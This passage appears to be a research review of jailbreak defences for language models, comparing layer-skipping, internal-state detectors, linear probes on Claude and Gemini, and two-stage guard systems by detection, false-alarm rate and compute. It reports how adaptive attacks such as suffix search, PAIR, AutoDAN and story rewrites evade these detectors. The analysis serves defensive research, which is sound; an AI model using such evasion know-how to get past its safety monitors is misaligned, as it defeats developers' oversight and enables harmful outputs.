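In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) chose which layers to skip based on the prompt. They trained a small classifier for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. When a layer's classifier gives a jailbreak probability above 0.7, the model skips that layer, leaving the residual stream unchanged. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts. Skipping only the attention part of those layers stopped 61 jailbreaks and preserved 92 normal answers.

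Kadali and Papalexakis used a version of the model from which others had removed the refusal behaviour, so that existing safeguards couldn't influence the result. Because such a model can't return to refusing, they counted truncated, repetitive or incoherent output as a successful defence, and their totals don't separate it from sensible harmless answers. The results are therefore what one would expect if the detector caught 78 percent of jailbreaks and skipping layers then ruined the model's output. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers on the same prompts would show whether the choice of layers matters.

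Most of the 22 remaining jailbreaks assigned the model a persona, and the test included no optimised suffixes. A model that doesn't refuse would also answer a harmful request that contains no jailbreak wording, and classifiers that have learned to recognise such wording might miss that request.

### One layer or several

The original JBShield, a detector that reads internal states, failed against attackers who knew how it worked. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, built a replacement detector for Llama 3 8B. It measures the cosine between the state and a refusal direction at layers 18, 25 and 32, for each of the last five tokens. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance (the formula used for separability) from these 15 numbers to the average for a group of harmless prompts and to the average for a group of plain harmful ones. It flags a prompt that is far from both averages.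 The detector needs no examples of jailbreaks, and it relies on the model itself to refuse plain harmful requests.

Derya and Sunar tested several sets of layers on 164 adaptive jailbreaks aimed at the old JBShield, with the threshold set to give about 5 percent false alarms.

| Layers | Jailbreaks detected (percent) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 97.6 | 0.992 |
| 25 | 68.9 | 0.946 |
| 32 | 95.1 | 0.987 |
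| 18 and 32 | 99.4 | 0.996 |
| 18, 25 and 32 | 100 | 0.995 |
| 18, 22, 25, 29 and 32 | 100 | 0.996 |

Adding layer 32 to layer 18 raised the number of detected jailbreaks only from 160 to 163. The drop at layer 25 is much larger and shows that detectability need not change smoothly with depth. The search that produced these jailbreaks targeted either layer 18 or layer 32, which may be why those two layers work so well. The number of tokens mattered at least as much as the number of layers. With all three layers but only the last token, detection was 92.7 percent.

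Anthropic's work on Claude offers broader evidence for using several layers. Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested them on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. About 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded when the probe used every layer, and the rate was always higher when it used fewer. Developers have little reason to leave layers out, because using all of them takes little compute. The probe computes a weighted sum of every layer's state, which takes about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 entries per state. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token.

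Kramár and colleagues placed their Gemini probes at a middle layer without comparing other depths, so their choice isn't evidence that the middle is best. In their tests, the way a probe combined tokens made a large difference. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99 percent of attacks hidden in very long prompts, where 50 harmful tokens can make up less than 0.006 percent of a 900,000-token prompt and so have little effect on the average. The probe they selected averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, and it missed 3 percent. They trained it only on short prompts, since training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

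### Attackers who know the detector

Derya and Sunar also attacked their own detector, giving the attacker its layers, calibration data and threshold. The best attack succeeded on 7 percent of prompts and took about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on the old version. The attacker has to suppress the refusal while keeping all 15 cosines at values typical of harmless prompts, and these aims conflict. Successful searches took 181 steps on average, compared with 515 for all searches. This suggests the conflict is weak for a few requests and hard to overcome for the rest.

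The 7 percent applies to only one way of searching for suffixes, so it isn't an upper limit. The detector missed 42 percent of PAIR prompts and 28 percent of AutoDAN prompts, although neither attack was aimed at it. An attacker who knows the detector could start from fluent rewrites like these. Derya and Sunar tested only one model and no attacks that alter the embeddings directly. They note that other researchers have used such attacks to defeat detectors that compute the same distance using raw internal states.

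As with Sentinel, using more layers seems to make an attack more expensive without ruling it out.

Lin and colleagues tested the noise search by rerunning PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo against the defended models, so that the attacks could learn from failures. PAIR succeeded on at most 4 percent of prompts. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 17 to 33 percent, up to 7 percentage points more than before. Neither attack used the details of the search, so this is a mild test of the defence against an attacker who knows it.

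The test that Kramár and colleagues call adaptive red teaming is even milder, because the attacks don't respond to the probe. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote harmful requests as stories, and another model checked that the answers were harmful. The selected probe missed 42 percent of these attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, missed 21 percent. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

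### Detectors in use

Both companies combine probes with language models. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a linear probe scores every exchange while the model writes. If the smoothed score exceeds a threshold, a classifier made from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the two. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier.

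The table compares this system with three predecessors. Attackers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $35,000. A serious vulnerability is an attack that worked on more than five of the eight.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Refusals on real traffic (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
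| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 |

The newest system clearly uses less compute, but it may not be more robust. If it were only as robust as the oldest, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find 3.7 vulnerabilities, and would still find one or none about 12 percent of the time. The tests also differed in the models guarded, the reward scheme and some of the questions. Still, in an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found an attack on the newest system that worked on all eight questions at the required level of detail. These attackers could only query the system, whereas those in the academic tests could also compute derivatives through the probe.

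Kramár and colleagues report that their results informed probes now running in Gemini products. These probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7 percent of harmless questions about cybersecurity. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model, flagged fewer of the coding prompts (0.3 percent) but more of the cybersecurity questions (14.1 percent).

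### What a guard costs at each position

Nearly all the prompts a public service receives are harmless, so a guard's drawbacks depend mostly on how it handles those. The next table gives the false-alarm rates in a common unit. The studies used different prompts, and two of the rates come from only 100 prompts each.

| Guard | Harmless prompts flagged or disrupted (percent) | Per million | Test prompts |
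|---|---|---|---|
| Noise search | 0–2 | Up to 20,000 | General instructions |
| Layer skipping | 6 | 60,000 | Benign prompts from a public collection |
| Rebuilt JBShield | 7 | 70,000 | General instructions |
| Gemini probe alone | 0.7 | 7,000 | Coding prompts |
| Claude probe with classifier | At most 0.05 | At most 500 | Real traffic |

The last figure is an upper limit because it includes correct refusals.

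Blocking attacks before the first layer saves little computation. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, blocking every attack there saves about 0.1 percent. An input classifier that uses 5 percent as much computation as the main model would use fifty times what it saves, because it checks every prompt. The stronger reason to block attacks early is that the model never starts on a harmful answer.

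The model has to pass the whole prompt through all its layers before it can write the first token, so even a probe at the last layer returns its score before any text appears. Speed is therefore no reason to choose an earlier layer, and the last layer can draw on the most context. A separate input classifier, however, delays the answer unless it runs alongside the model.

The noise search acts at the embeddings, yet it needs the most compute per prompt of these defences. It stops early only when it finds a refusal, so a harmless prompt normally goes through every trial. Lin and colleagues needed about 50 trials to detect 90 percent of jailbreaks. Each trial may require only the first few words of an answer. If the noise affects only the last token, the model can also reuse its stored states for the earlier ones. But the search also perturbs randomly chosen tokens, and the model then has to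 recompute everything from the first altered token onwards.

An output guard can judge the answer itself, but it has to run for as long as the model writes, so the compute it needs rises quickly with its size. The single classifier for whole exchanges used 50% more compute than the pair of classifiers it replaced. Unless the developer holds the text back, the user may also have seen part of the answer by the time an output guard flags a problem.

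A two-stage defence can tolerate more false alarms in its first stage, because flagged prompts go to a second check instead of being refused. The rebuilt JBShield detector flags 7 percent of harmless prompts, which is too many to refuse but close to the 5.5 percent of traffic that the Claude probe passes to its second stage. A low-compute detector inside the model could therefore work at a threshold that would be useless if the detector were used alone, as long as the second stage can recognise the attacks passed to it.
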